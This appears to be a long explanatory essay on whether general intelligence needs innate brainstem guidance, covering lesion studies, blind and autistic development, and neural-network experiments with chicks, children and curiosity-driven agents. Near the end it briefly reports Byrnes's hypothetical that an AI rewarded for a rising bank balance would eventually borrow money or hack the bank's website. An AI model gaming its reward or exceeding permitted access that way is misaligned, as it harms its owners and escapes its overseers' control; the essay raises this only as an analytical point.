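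*A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012) reports that the same kind of lesion disturbed the capuchins' social behaviour only temporarily. This is the closest anyone has come to removing the supposed location of CONSPEC from an infant primate, and the recovery suggests that social development can continue without it. According to *Autism Pathogenesis*, however, the neurologist Derek Denny-Brown studied monkeys and a 17-year-old girl with collicular damage more than half a century ago and concluded that the colliculus was essential for social development. The most useful thing to know would be whether monkeys that lose the colliculus in infancy develop normal face patches, but nobody seems to have tested this.

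### Animals without a cortex

The rest of the brain can support many behaviours without the cortex. In *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy* (1976), researchers removed the cortex from newborn kittens and watched them grow up. As adults, the cats ate, drank, groomed themselves, mated and looked after kittens. They used sight and touch to get around, and the researchers trained two of them to choose between visual patterns in a maze.

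*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats, too, still feed, swim, fight and mate without most of their neocortex, though often at the wrong time or place. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* reports that rats need the cortex to adjust their play to a particular partner, but not to make the movements themselves. Rats without a cortex can also learn to swim to a platform they can see, but not to one hidden just below the surface, which they would have to find from landmarks around the pool.

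Animals that have lost most of their cortex can still learn simple tasks quickly. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by Oakley in which rats that had lost 98.8% of their neocortex needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the first stage of training for a food reward. So an infant animal may not be using its cortex when it moves sensibly or even learns a simple association. Learning outside the cortex may also explain part of a monkey's recovery from an early lesion.

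Primates probably depend more on the cortex, partly because an adult monkey's colliculus hardly responds to visual stimuli when the route through V1 is inactive. In hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. Doctors often classify children with this condition as being in a vegetative state, but Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* reports that Merker saw such children giggle when he spent a week with five of their families in 2004. He argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that a system in the upper brainstem organises behaviour. However, some of these children have remnants of cortex, and none develops anything like general intelligence.

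Lesions can also mislead because damage in one place disables another, so an ability lost after an injury may have depended on a structure the injury didn't touch. If a cat loses the visual cortex on one side, it stops responding to things on the other side. The physiologist James Sprague found that damaging the colliculus on the undamaged side could bring the responses back. Part of the original blindness came from the other colliculus, which was intact but suppressed. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes a possible human example, an adult whose neglect of the left side disappeared after a midbrain tumour damaged one colliculus.

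### Preterm infants with slow brainstem signals

Damaging a baby's brainstem for an experiment would be unethical, but researchers can study preterm babies whose brainstems already work poorly. Doctors can test brainstem function by playing clicks and recording from the scalp as the signal passes through each stage of the brainstem.

Ronny Geva and colleagues (2013), in *Neonatal brainstem dysfunction risks infant social engagement*, tested brainstem signals in 125 babies born before 35 weeks and observed them again at four months. Babies with delayed signals looked away sooner during face-to-face play, but not when the adult wore a mask or when toys partly hid the adult's face. This seems more like difficulty in coping with a face than a failure to notice one.

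Geva, Dital and colleagues followed 44 preterm children for eight years (*Brainstem as a developmental gateway to social attention*, 2017). Children with poor brainstem signals as newborns found it harder to engage with socially neutral cues than with non-social ones, and their brain rhythms differed from the other children's.

The researchers matched the groups for complications around birth, so general ill health is a less likely explanation. But the test measures the hearing pathway, not the circuits that turn the eyes towards a face, and whatever delayed the brainstem may also have affected the cortex. The findings are about the regulation of attention and give no reason to think that children with slow brainstem signals cannot learn to recognise faces, talk or plan.

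### People born blind, and people who gain sight late

People born blind can learn to speak, reason and plan as well as anyone else, even though they cannot use an innate preference for the sight of a face and, if born without eyes, have no retinal waves. General intelligence therefore does not require innate guidance of vision. But blindness leaves other innate guidance in place, because a blind infant's brainstem still responds to sounds and touch, and the infant may have an innate interest in speech.

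People born blind still develop a face region in the cortex. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned people born blind as they felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. Part of their fusiform cortex responded most to the faces, and it was in about the same place as the face region in sighted people.

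This is hard to explain if face regions form where they do because infants look straight at faces. Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections help determine the location, since they found similar connections in blind and sighted people. Monkeys that had never seen a face did not develop normal face patches, but the blind participants had touched faces and listened to people all their lives. Both results would make sense if innate wiring suits a region to processing faces but the region still has to learn about them through whichever sense is available.

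Children who gain sight late provide a different test, because they missed the months in which newborns' visual preferences normally operate. Gandhi, Singh and colleagues (*Emergence of categorical face perception after extended early-onset blindness*, 2017) studied children in India who had surgery after years of blindness from cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. The children were at first very poor at telling faces from other patterns, but improved greatly over the following months. Their age may have helped, because an older child already knows that people have faces, can ask questions and has good reasons to look at whoever is speaking. The subcortical preference might also survive into later childhood, as Stein's experiments on adults suggest.

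Some abilities do not fully recover, even after a much shorter delay. In *Early visual experience and face processing*, Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001) tested 14 people born with dense cataracts who had surgery at two to six months. At least nine years later, they could distinguish faces by the shape of the eyes or mouth as well as other people, but were worse at noticing differences in the spacing between features.

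It is hard to tell which loss caused this, because early blindness removes patterned images, practice at looking and any benefit of the newborn's preferences all at once. The order of experience may matter too. MIT's *Babies' poor vision may help organize visual brain pathways* describes artificial networks that formed a distinct group of units for coarse, colourless patterns only when their training began with images like those a newborn sees. A child who gains sight late may miss much of this blurry stage.

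Unequal input to the two eyes can do more harm than no input to either. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, kittens reared in darkness had smaller deficits in following and striking at objects than kittens using an eye that had been closed while the other was open. The open eye had probably taken over connections that the closed eye would have used. According to Mitchell and Maurer (2022), the period in which abnormal input can damage an ability may last much longer than the ability normally takes to develop, or may be surprisingly short. So a lasting deficit doesn't show that an ability needed guidance at the age when it usually appears.

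### Early social attention in autism

Autism affects social communication and often attention to faces. Many researchers have looked for its origins in infancy, usually by studying the younger siblings of autistic children, about one in five of whom are later diagnosed. *Face processing in animal models* reports that newborns with a raised likelihood of autism respond less to face-like patterns than other newborns.

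A difference between groups of newborns is hard to interpret when most of the babies will never be diagnosed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that typical newborns spend 60% of their looking time on a face and the siblings average 56%. If the difference came entirely from the fifth of siblings who will become autistic, those babies would have to average only 40%. If it were spread evenly across the siblings, the reduced preference would be a mild family trait, and most of the babies with it would not become autistic.

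Jones and Klin (2013) avoided this problem by waiting for the diagnoses. In *Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants later diagnosed with autism*, they repeatedly recorded where infants looked while watching videos of a friendly woman. They mainly compared 11 boys who later received a diagnosis with 25 who did not. At two months, both groups looked at the woman's eyes about as much. After that, attention to eyes declined only in the boys who were later diagnosed.

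This would be surprising if autism began with a missing newborn reflex. Morton and Johnson think the cortex takes over at roughly two months, so the decline might begin then because eyes are not rewarding or informative for the cortical system. But this task could have missed a weakness in an early reflex, and 11 boys is a small sample for a condition that varies so much.

The two main explanations give the brainstem different roles. In the first, children lack social motivation, so they attend less to people and learn less about them. In the second, a fault in the subcortical face pathway comes first and deprives the cortex of experience. Jure (2022) takes the second view in *The “Primitive Brain Dysfunction” Theory of Autism* and places the crucial fault in how early vision changes brainstem nuclei, especially the superior colliculus. *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Motion Anomalies in Autism*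 connects unusual motion perception to the early pathway from the pulvinar to MT. These are still hypotheses, because the colliculus is small and deep, and current scanners reveal little about it in infants.

Attention to faces partly predicts later social behaviour. Chawarska and colleagues found that when infants looked more at a speaker's face at four months, their parents had fewer concerns about their social behaviour at 18 months, but the correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Only two of the infants in that follow-up later had autism.

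Chicks allow a more direct experiment. In *Embryonic exposure to valproic acid impairs social predispositions of newly-hatched chicks*, Sgadò and colleagues (2018) injected eggs with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that raises the likelihood of autism in children exposed to it before birth. The treated chicks lacked the usual unlearned preference for a stuffed hen but still imprinted on an object they had been shown. Lesions in earlier experiments had the opposite effect, removing the learning and sparing the preference. The result is good evidence that imprinting can work without the preference for hens, but because the drug acts throughout the brain, the experiment does not show where the preference comes from.

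### Do unusual social drives show that intelligence does not need them?

Byrnes separates the innate drives a brain needs to become generally intelligent from all the others. He considers curiosity necessary and thinks attention to people and speech may be too. He considers social instincts such as sympathy, guilt and the desire for status unnecessary, because people who differ greatly in them can all be intelligent. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and other people and could carry out elaborate plans. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient called SM, who has no working amygdala and few negative social emotions.

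The argument is valid, since one intelligent person who lacked a drive would show that intelligence doesn't require it, but it is hard to find someone who lacks a drive completely. Byrnes himself doubts that these groups have fundamentally different circuits. He suspects that each drive has an adjustable strength, which in some people is so low that the drive is effectively absent. He also says that the sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than toys. A child with that interest would have plenty of reason to study faces and learn to talk.

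SM is a weaker example than she seems, because Byrnes places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so on his account her brainstem and hypothalamus are intact. Her disease probably destroyed the amygdala during childhood, after much of her early learning. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein and colleagues (2013) found that she panicked when she inhaled air high in carbon dioxide, so she could still feel fear. Infant monkeys are a better test of early loss. Macaques that lost the amygdala at two weeks of age still interacted mostly normally with their mothers, but that experiment measured social behaviour, not intelligence.

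Another gap in the argument is that different people lack different social drives. One person may feel little guilt and another little interest in company, but this does not show that someone could lack every social drive and still become intelligent. Monkeys can still direct their eyes after losing either the colliculus or the frontal eye field, but not after losing both. Social drives might be interchangeable in the same way, so that any one of several is enough to make a child attend to people.

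Children who compensate for lacking the usual social drives are weaker evidence against the need for innate signals than they first appear. If an autistic child learns language through a fascination with letters, or a callous child learns about people in order to get what he wants, the usual drive was not required, but the substitute may also be innate. These children also grow up among adults who talk to them, teach them and keep them safe, so we can infer little from their development about whether a whole community without social drives could produce intelligent children.

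Some evidence suggests that a weak interest in faces and weak social feelings go together from early on. Bedford, Pickles and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced face preference in infancy*, compared how 213 five-week-olds followed a face and a red ball. Infants with less preference for the face had slightly more callous and unemotional traits at two and a half. If this finding holds, some people with psychopathic traits may have started with less attention to faces as well as less sympathy, which would extend Byrnes's argument to a drive that he thinks may be necessary. But a reduced preference for faces doesn't mean the drive is absent, and faces are only one of the things that might draw a child towards people.

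The human cases therefore support Byrnes's claim about sympathy and guilt fairly well, but they are poor evidence about attention to people in general and provide almost no evidence about curiosity, orienting or basic rewards. Everyone in these cases felt hunger and pain, and had a brainstem that turned them towards at least some sounds, sights or touches. No known person has developed entirely without brainstem guidance, and such a person could hardly exist, because the brainstem also controls breathing and wakefulness.

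## Computer models that learn with and without innate guidance

Researchers can train the same artificial network with and without a built-in bias and compare the results. They cannot run the equivalent experiment on children, who need a brainstem to survive. Such comparisons can show how much a particular bias helps a particular network, and whether a task can be learned without it. They cannot show how the cortex develops, because these networks are much simpler than brains and often learn by different rules.

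### Learning about hands from a motion cue

Hands are hard to learn about without labels, because they are small, keep changing shape and rarely stand out in an image. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) gave their program one hint, a built-in detector for "mover" events. In these events something, usually a hand, moves into contact with a stationary object, which then moves or changes.

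The detector doesn't need to recognise any objects. It divides the video into small squares and looks for a square that has been still for two seconds, has motion flow in and out again within a second, and is then still for another two seconds but looks different. This happens when a hand picks up a cup or puts one down. The program then learns in stages:

1. It cuts out the part of the image around each mover event, labels it as a hand, and trains a hand detector on 2,500 of these patches.
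2. It follows each hand it detects for up to two seconds, which provides views of the same hand in other shapes. It also learns where hands are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It can then find a hand with an unfamiliar shape if the arm is in a familiar position, and the new shapes help it learn new arm positions.
3. People usually look at an object as they touch it. At each mover event, the program therefore stores a picture of the person's face with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where someone new is looking, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions.

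Only about 65% of the patches that the program labelled as hands really showed hands. Yet when the first hand detector reported only its most confident detections, 97% of them were right. This is a working example of a learner outdoing the crude detector that trained it. Those detections covered just 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly hands grasping something, but after three rounds of the second stage the program did nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had labelled. Its estimates of gaze direction were nearly as accurate as those of two adult observers. (The researchers had removed 80 of the 887 test images, because the face detector had failed on them or both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees.)

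Ullman and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing 2,500 patches that might show hands.

| How the program chose patches | Share that showed hands | Number of hands |
|---|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% | about 1,620 |
| Any motion | 16.8% | 420 |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% | 45 |
| Parts of the image that stand out | 0.5% | about 12 |
| Parts likely to contain an object | 0.2% | 5 |

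A hand detector trained on patches with any motion was right in 27% of its most confident detections, compared with 91% for one trained on mover events from the same videos. Half of the motion patches came from a video of people walking without handling anything, in which the mover detector found no mover events. A detector trained on views of one's own hands was right only about 15% of the time on other people's freely moving hands, and less often on hands handling objects.

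These comparisons are good evidence that a simple cue can greatly reduce the data needed for learning, but weaker evidence that learning about hands requires one. The alternatives were methods from 2012, and a modern network with enough video might discover hands without any cue. The program also relied on more than the mover detector, including a ready-made face detector and a camera that never moved. An infant's eyes and head move constantly, so few parts of the image on its retina stay still for two seconds, and the infant's brain would have to compensate for these movements before it could use this rule. Ullman and colleagues also leave open whether infants' sensitivity to mover events is innate or learned early from something simpler.

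In the model, a mover event works as a teaching signal because it both selects a patch and labels it. This makes it similar to the internal training signals that Marblestone and colleagues propose, but the model would work equally well whether the detector were in the midbrain or the cortex.

### An early concept of living things

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested whether information about which things are alive helps a network make predictions. Their networks were given three simple pictures of an actor and two objects, and had to predict whether the actor would next go left or right. Animate actors, such as people and animals, returned to the object they had approached before, even if it had moved. Inanimate actors, such as a suitcase, returned to the same place. One network received the label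 "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor, and the other did not. The label initially had no meaning for the network.

With 320 training examples, the network with the label predicted perfectly, and the network without it was right about 80% of the time. Four times as many examples raised the accuracy of the network without the label only to 87%. In a harder test with new actors, each sequence first showed how the actor behaved, so a network could in principle have predicted correctly without the label. The network with the label was again perfect, but the other reached only 65%.

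However, the label was always correct, and the network had it during both training and testing. A real detector would make mistakes, and a network that relied on a wrong label would predict the wrong side when the two objects had swapped places. A detector that was right 80% of the time would therefore support only about 80% accuracy by itself, which is no better than the network without a label achieved from 320 examples. The experiment therefore shows the value of a perfect early concept, which an infant might have learned rather than been born with.

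### A preference for faces learned before birth

An innate bias could also be training data. *Learning Innate Face Preferences* (Bednar and Miikkulainen, 2001) proposed that the brainstem trains the cortex to detect faces before birth. During REM sleep, bursts of activity called PGO waves travel from the pons, part of the brainstem, to the visual thalamus and cortex. Fetuses seem to spend much of their time in REM sleep.

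Bednar and Miikkulainen's model had a retina, a thalamus, V1 and a higher cortical area whose neurons each covered a region as large as a nearby face. Neurons in both cortical areas started with no preferences and learned by strengthening connections between cells that were active together. The researchers first trained V1 on 10,000 images of scattered discs, after which its neurons responded to lines at particular angles. They then trained the higher area on 10,000 images of three dark dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth.

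They assumed that a newborn looks at whichever pattern most strongly activates its highest visual area. With this assumption, the model preferred the same pattern as newborns in every comparison where newborns had shown a preference, including those in the experiments by Goren and Johnson. It also preferred one face-like pattern for which newborns had shown no reliable preference. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model because the three dots came from Morton and Johnson's theory, which was based on some of the same experiments.

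The tests with photographs are more informative, since nobody had designed the dots to fit them. The higher area responded to 91% of 150 photographs of men's faces and to 4.3% of 348 images of natural scenes. The ratio is about 21 to one, compared with eight to one for the hypothetical detector in the earlier calculation. But the faces were all the right size and on blank backgrounds, so the ratio would probably be lower in an ordinary room.

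The model predicts that newborns will prefer three dots arranged like a face to an equally top-heavy pattern with both eye dots shifted to one side. Turati and colleagues found no reliable difference in a similar comparison, but the sample was small.

This proposal avoids part of the addressing problem, because the genome would have to specify a pattern of three dots but not which cortical neurons would come to represent faces. Bednar and Miikkulainen also mention preliminary results in which a model trained on such patterns later learned real faces faster and better than one with a random start.

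The model's main weakness is that nobody knew what shape of activity PGO waves produce in the visual system. If the waves contain nothing like three dots, they could not train a face detector in this way. The model also places the detector in the cortex, which may have little control over a newborn's eyes. According to the paper, the same kind of training could build a subcortical detector instead.

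### Training on retinal waves

Researchers have recorded the shape of retinal waves, so models based on them need less guesswork. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) used about 60,000 frames of film of retinal waves in young mice to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They trained it to give similar outputs for consecutive frames and different outputs for frames from other waves. They then froze the network and trained only a final layer to sort ordinary photographs.

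Training on waves clearly helped the network recognise photographs that had shifted position, and slightly helped it sort photographs into categories. When the researchers shuffled the order of the wave frames, the network did worse on shifted photographs than one with no wave training. A convolutional network already has an orderly map of the image, so smoothly moving waves seem to provide something beyond a map. However, the researchers froze the network, so they measured what it could do at "birth" and not whether it would learn faster afterwards.

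In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used transformers, which have less built-in spatial structure. A transformer divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them, but has no built-in rule that neighbouring patches belong together. They trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of waves simulated with settings for chicks. The networks learned to give similar outputs for images that occurred within the same 300 milliseconds.

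Before training, the networks had none of the three features the researchers were looking for. After training, their early layers distinguished lines at different angles, their later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and units in later layers responded to larger parts of the image. A newborn's visual system has a similar organisation. None of these features appeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the images. Pandey and colleagues also describe an earlier project, *ReWaRD* (2023), in which convolutional networks trained on still images of waves developed edge detectors like those in V1. So motion may matter more for a transformer than for a convolutional network, which has spatial structure built in.

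The waves' lack of colour information does not fully explain why the transformers grouped objects by shape and ignored colour. The scrambled waves lacked that information too, and networks trained on them did not learn to group objects by shape. The transformers were not completely general learners, however. Each patch was a square of neighbouring pixels, so the researchers had already supplied some information about which pixels belong together.

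Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, because genes build the retina that produces the waves. Their simulation suggests that the genome can provide innate guidance through a source of training data instead of a detailed wiring plan. The simulation doesn't show that brains depend on the waves, and Bock and colleagues found fairly normal visual maps in people whose eyes had never developed.

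### Digital twins of a chick's chamber

Justin Wood's group has used digital twins, which are simulated copies of an animal's rearing chamber, to test whether artificial networks can learn what chicks learn from the same surroundings. The live chicks spent their first week with one virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, and could then recognise it from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. The researchers moved a virtual camera around a copy of the chamber, trained networks on what it recorded, and tested them on the same views as the chicks.

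In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, five kinds of convolutional network learned from 10,000 of these images without labels. They distinguished the familiar object from an unfamiliar one in new views with between 68.5% and 82.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then varied the size of the networks and the amount of training. Some of the results show how much depended on the architecture:

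| Convolutional network | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from the order of images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Transformers could also do the task. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained them on 80,000 images, or a little over two hours of video at ten images a second. Most sizes of transformer did as well as the chicks or better, although a convolutional network trained the same way scored 7.3 percentage points higher. In the later study, most of the networks that learned from the order of images also did well or badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. This is some evidence that they learn in similar ways, though certain viewpoints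 may be hard for any system.

A success like this can refute the claim that a task is impossible without innate knowledge. Wood originally concluded from the chicks' rapid learning that they hatch with powerful machinery for recognising objects from any view. He and his colleagues withdrew that conclusion after the simulations, because a more general learner could acquire the ability from the images available in the chamber. They now propose that chicks hatch with a general ability to learn from sequences of images. This is plausible, but the simulations show only that such a learner could do what a chick does, and a chick might still use innate knowledge of objects.

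When comparing a model with an animal, shared failures can be more revealing than shared successes, because many different systems can solve an easy task. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks could not recognise line drawings of objects. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, Pandey, Wood and Wood found that transformers reared on line drawings also failed to learn object recognition, whereas convolutional networks succeeded. In this respect, transformers are the better model of a chick because they fail where chicks do.

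### What the experimenters supplied

The researchers gave these networks some help that is easy to miss. One learning method treated blurred or recoloured copies of an image as the same thing, which in effect built in the assumption that blur and colour are unimportant. The methods that learn from the order of images do not need altered copies. They rely instead on the much weaker assumption that images close together in time usually show the same thing, which evolution could easily have built into a learning rule.

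To test each trained network, the researchers usually trained a final layer on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. A chick gets no labels and has seen only one of the objects before the test. The networks still did better than chance when the researchers trained the final layer on labelled images from a single range.

The researchers therefore trained networks without labels to reconstruct images of the familiar object, then checked whether they made larger errors on the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers did, but the differences were small. The statistics for the convolutional network imply a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, so someone who compared one random image of each object and guessed that the one with the larger error was unfamiliar would be right only about 57% of the time. That may be enough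 information for a chick, which can look at the objects for 20 minutes and combine many views, but it is much weaker evidence than an accuracy of over 80%.

Of the help the network received, the camera's movement matters most to the question of innate guidance. As the virtual camera crossed the chamber, the program kept it pointed at the object, then turned it 30 degrees in each direction once it had stopped. A live chick has to keep the object in view by itself, probably with help from its orienting reflexes. The network learned without such reflexes because the program aimed the camera for it.

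This may not have mattered much in a small white room with only one object. The researchers also trained networks on the same number of images from cameras that adults wore on their heads during everyday activities. These networks recognised the chicks' objects about as well as networks trained in the virtual chamber, so training on those particular objects was not necessary. But the adults' eyes and interests had guided where the cameras pointed. A better control would be to move the virtual camera at random through a room with many distractions.

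### Networks that have learned nothing

The untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%, so most of its eventual success did not come from learning. Its filters had random strengths, but they were arranged in layers that combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. This arrangement preserves enough information about shape for a final layer trained with labels to reach that score. Untrained transformers lack this advantage, and making them larger did not help.

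*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek et al., 2021) reported that a convolutional network with random connections contained units that responded more to faces than to other objects. A final layer trained on the responses of these units could tell faces from other images. Finding face-selective neurons in a newborn animal would therefore not prove that those neurons evolved to detect faces, because a large network with the right general structure may contain such units by chance.

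However, a randomly wired network would not turn towards a face. The addressing problem applies here too, because the face-selective units would be in different places in networks with different random connections. So untrained networks help explain selective neurons in the cortex more than they help explain the behaviour of newborns. They also fit Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch, since the selective units do nothing useful until something learns to use their output.

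### Video from children's heads

Children's surroundings are much richer than a chick's chamber, and researchers can record them with small cameras on children's heads. Networks trained on such video without labels can predict activity in several visual brain areas as accurately as networks trained with labels, according to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from one child. The network learned to match many common words with pictures, choosing the correct picture out of four about 62% of the time.

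These results are good evidence that a general learner can learn a lot from a child's experience without innate knowledge of objects or words, but not that it could do so without innate guidance, because the child had already selected what the camera recorded. The camera moved with the child's head, which turned towards voices, movement and faces. The network learned from video shaped by this guidance and by the parents' help, without having to produce either.

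If selection matters, data that follow the child's eyes as well as the head should be even better. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Active Gaze Behavior Boosts Self-Supervised Object Learning*, using recordings of toddlers who wore eye trackers as they played. They cropped each video frame around the point where the toddler was looking, and found that this helped a network learn to recognise objects from different views. Toddlers' gaze also produced more robust learning than adults' gaze, mostly because toddlers looked for longer at objects they were holding.

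This supports the idea that children learn well partly because of where they look, but it does not show that they look there innately. A toddler has had a year or more to learn where to look, and holding a toy close to the face selects the input as effectively as any reflex. Recordings from the first weeks of life would be more relevant, because learned interests would have had less time to develop. Researchers could train one network on the parts of the scene that newborns looked at and another on equally large parts chosen at random from the same video.

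### Agents that choose their own input

Some early results that suggested curiosity might be enough to guide a learner that chooses its own input depended heavily on the design of the video games used. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents played Atari and other video games without access to the score, and received a reward only when something happened that they had failed to predict. Many still learned to play well. Game designers put new sights beyond obstacles, and losing usually returns a player to a familiar starting point, so a curious agent tends to learn to survive and advance.

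In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 artificial chicks into virtual copies of the chambers used for real chicks and let them move around for a million time steps. Each agent received one of three rewards for novelty and no reward for approaching the object in its chamber. The researchers then measured how much time each agent spent near the familiar object when the opposite wall was blank.

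| Learner | What it found rewarding | Average share of time near the familiar object |
|---|---|---|
| Live chicks | Not known in full | 88% |
| Artificial chicks | Failing to predict the result of an action | 67% |
| Artificial chicks | Failing to predict the output of a random network | 59% |
| Artificial chicks | Images unlike earlier ones | 50% |

All the live chicks imprinted on the object, but only 37% of the artificial ones did. When the chicks had to recognise the object from new viewpoints, 87% of the live chicks and 5% of the artificial ones succeeded. Another 21% of the artificial chicks preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like the original view, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did from its new angle. Although the artificial chicks all had the same learning rules, they also varied much more than the live ones.

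Novelty is an odd substitute for whatever motivates a chick to imprint. A curious agent may approach a moving object at first because it is the most interesting thing in an empty white room, but the reward should fade as the object becomes familiar, whereas a chick grows more attached to an object as it gets to know it. The 37% of agents that imprinted show that this behaviour can arise without an innate reward for staying near a familiar object, though such a reward might be what makes it reliable.

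But the artificial chicks' visual networks had only two layers of filters, making them simpler than the networks that succeeded on recorded images, and the chicks learned by a different method. Their failures could therefore come from poor vision as well as from poor guidance. The failures are also weak evidence about the limits of AI in 2026, since Pak and colleagues used small networks and standard methods as a starting point.

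*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* describes a harder test, in which live and artificial chicks saw one object rotating in front of one background. All the live chicks later recognised the object against new backgrounds and from new viewpoints. None of the artificial chicks did, whichever learning algorithm they used. The artificial chicks had learned about the object and its background together.

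This is reasonable to learn if the object and its background have always appeared together. To separate them, a learner needs other evidence, such as the parts of the object moving together while the background stays still. Chicks may have an innate mechanism that does this, or a learning rule that uses motion more effectively. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because live and artificial chicks differ in too many other ways.

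A more direct test would give several groups of artificial chicks the same visual network and change only their innate guidance. One group would have curiosity alone, another would also turn automatically towards movement, and a third would receive a reward for staying near whatever it had seen most. If only the guided groups learned to recognise the object, the researchers could play video recorded from those chicks to an unguided network. If that network learned to recognise the object, guidance had helped by selecting the input. If it still failed, the reward had probably had an effect that better data could not provide.

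## How much innate circuitry a builder of brain-like AGI would have to know

When networks learned to recognise objects in a simulated chick's chamber, the researchers' program aimed their cameras. Someone who copied the cortex's learning algorithm would likewise have to supply whatever it needs from the brainstem and hypothalamus. How much neuroscience they would have to know depends on how many innate signals are necessary and how many of those ordinary engineering can replace.

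### Byrnes's three categories

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories. The first is whatever a learner needs to become generally intelligent. The second is other human drives, such as sympathy, guilt, awe, hunger, pain and fear of spiders. The third is drives that no animal has but that programmers can write into a reward function. His example is an AI that gets a reward when a company's bank balance rises.

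He expects any brain-like AGI to have the required ingredients, since it would not work without them. He also expects programmers to add invented drives, because rewarding the result you want is the obvious way to get it. He thinks the bank-balance drive would work for a while but fail once the AI could borrow money or hack the bank's website. The other human drives will be missing unless someone works out how they operate and persuades developers to include them.

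Byrnes's list of required ingredients is short and tentative. He includes curiosity, because a beginner does not yet know that exploring is useful. He thinks an innate interest in people, language and technology may be necessary too, along with signals that help set up the learning system's architecture. He admits that this last item is vague, but one example is that only part of the Learning Subsystem receives the brain's main reward signal. He leaves out sympathy and guilt, because people who seem to lack them can still be highly intelligent.

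These innate drives may be easy to supply. Machine learning researchers already have several working versions of curiosity, and Byrnes says that a drive to attend to language needs only a program that decides whether a sound is speech. Existing software is accurate enough for this. He thinks a competent researcher might find a good enough Steering Subsystem in a couple of tries, though he says it could also be very hard.

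A speech classifier is only part of a drive, because the builder still has to decide what happens when it detects speech. If the system gets a reward, it might learn to play itself the same recording all day. The builder could reduce the reward for repeated sounds, or could use the classifier only to choose recordings, which would give the system nothing to exploit. These are ordinary engineering problems, but they make the drive harder to build than the classifier.

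### The case for a long list

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give an anatomical reason to expect a lot of innate machinery. In recent atlases of the mouse brain, different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types of neuron, whereas most of the small nuclei in the brainstem and hypothalamus have distinct types of their own. They describe the contrast with a power law:

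number of cell types = constant × (number of neurons)^b

In the reported scaling relation, the number of cell types in a brain region is proportional to its number of neurons raised to the power b. The reported b is below 1 in the learning regions, which are the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. It is above 1 in the steering regions, which are the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a group of deep forebrain nuclei). To use invented values, if b were 0.2 in the learning regions, one with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 1.6 times as many cell types. If b were 1.2 in the steering regions, the same difference in neurons would give about 16 times as many.

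Their explanation is that evolution enlarges a learning system by copying the same module, but has to build each innate behaviour separately. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while adjusting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. The steering regions contain hundreds of such circuits. Chen and Macosko warn that researchers may be unable to rely on shared principles here the way they do in the cortex, and may have to study thousands of cell types individually.

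Marblestone thinks many of these circuits teach the cortex, and he told Patel that evolution could have encoded a whole curriculum in the genome. The neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly suggested in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024) that a "developmental curriculum" lies behind the brain's flexibility. If they are right, most of the curriculum is unknown. Marblestone says researchers do not know how most of these cells are connected or what they do, or even how many broad kinds of dopamine signal there are.

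### Complexity for survival and complexity for intelligence

Much of this complexity serves purposes that a computer does not have. For example, an AGI does not need to protect an airway when swallowing. Chen and Macosko explain the variety of cell types partly by an animal's need to handle many dangers without trial and error, because it cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. A builder can restart a simulated learner each time it "dies", even a million times.

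Marblestone points out in *Asterisk* that a reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution added intermediate rewards for things like play and exploration. A builder with plenty of computing power might manage with fewer of these rewards by training the system more.

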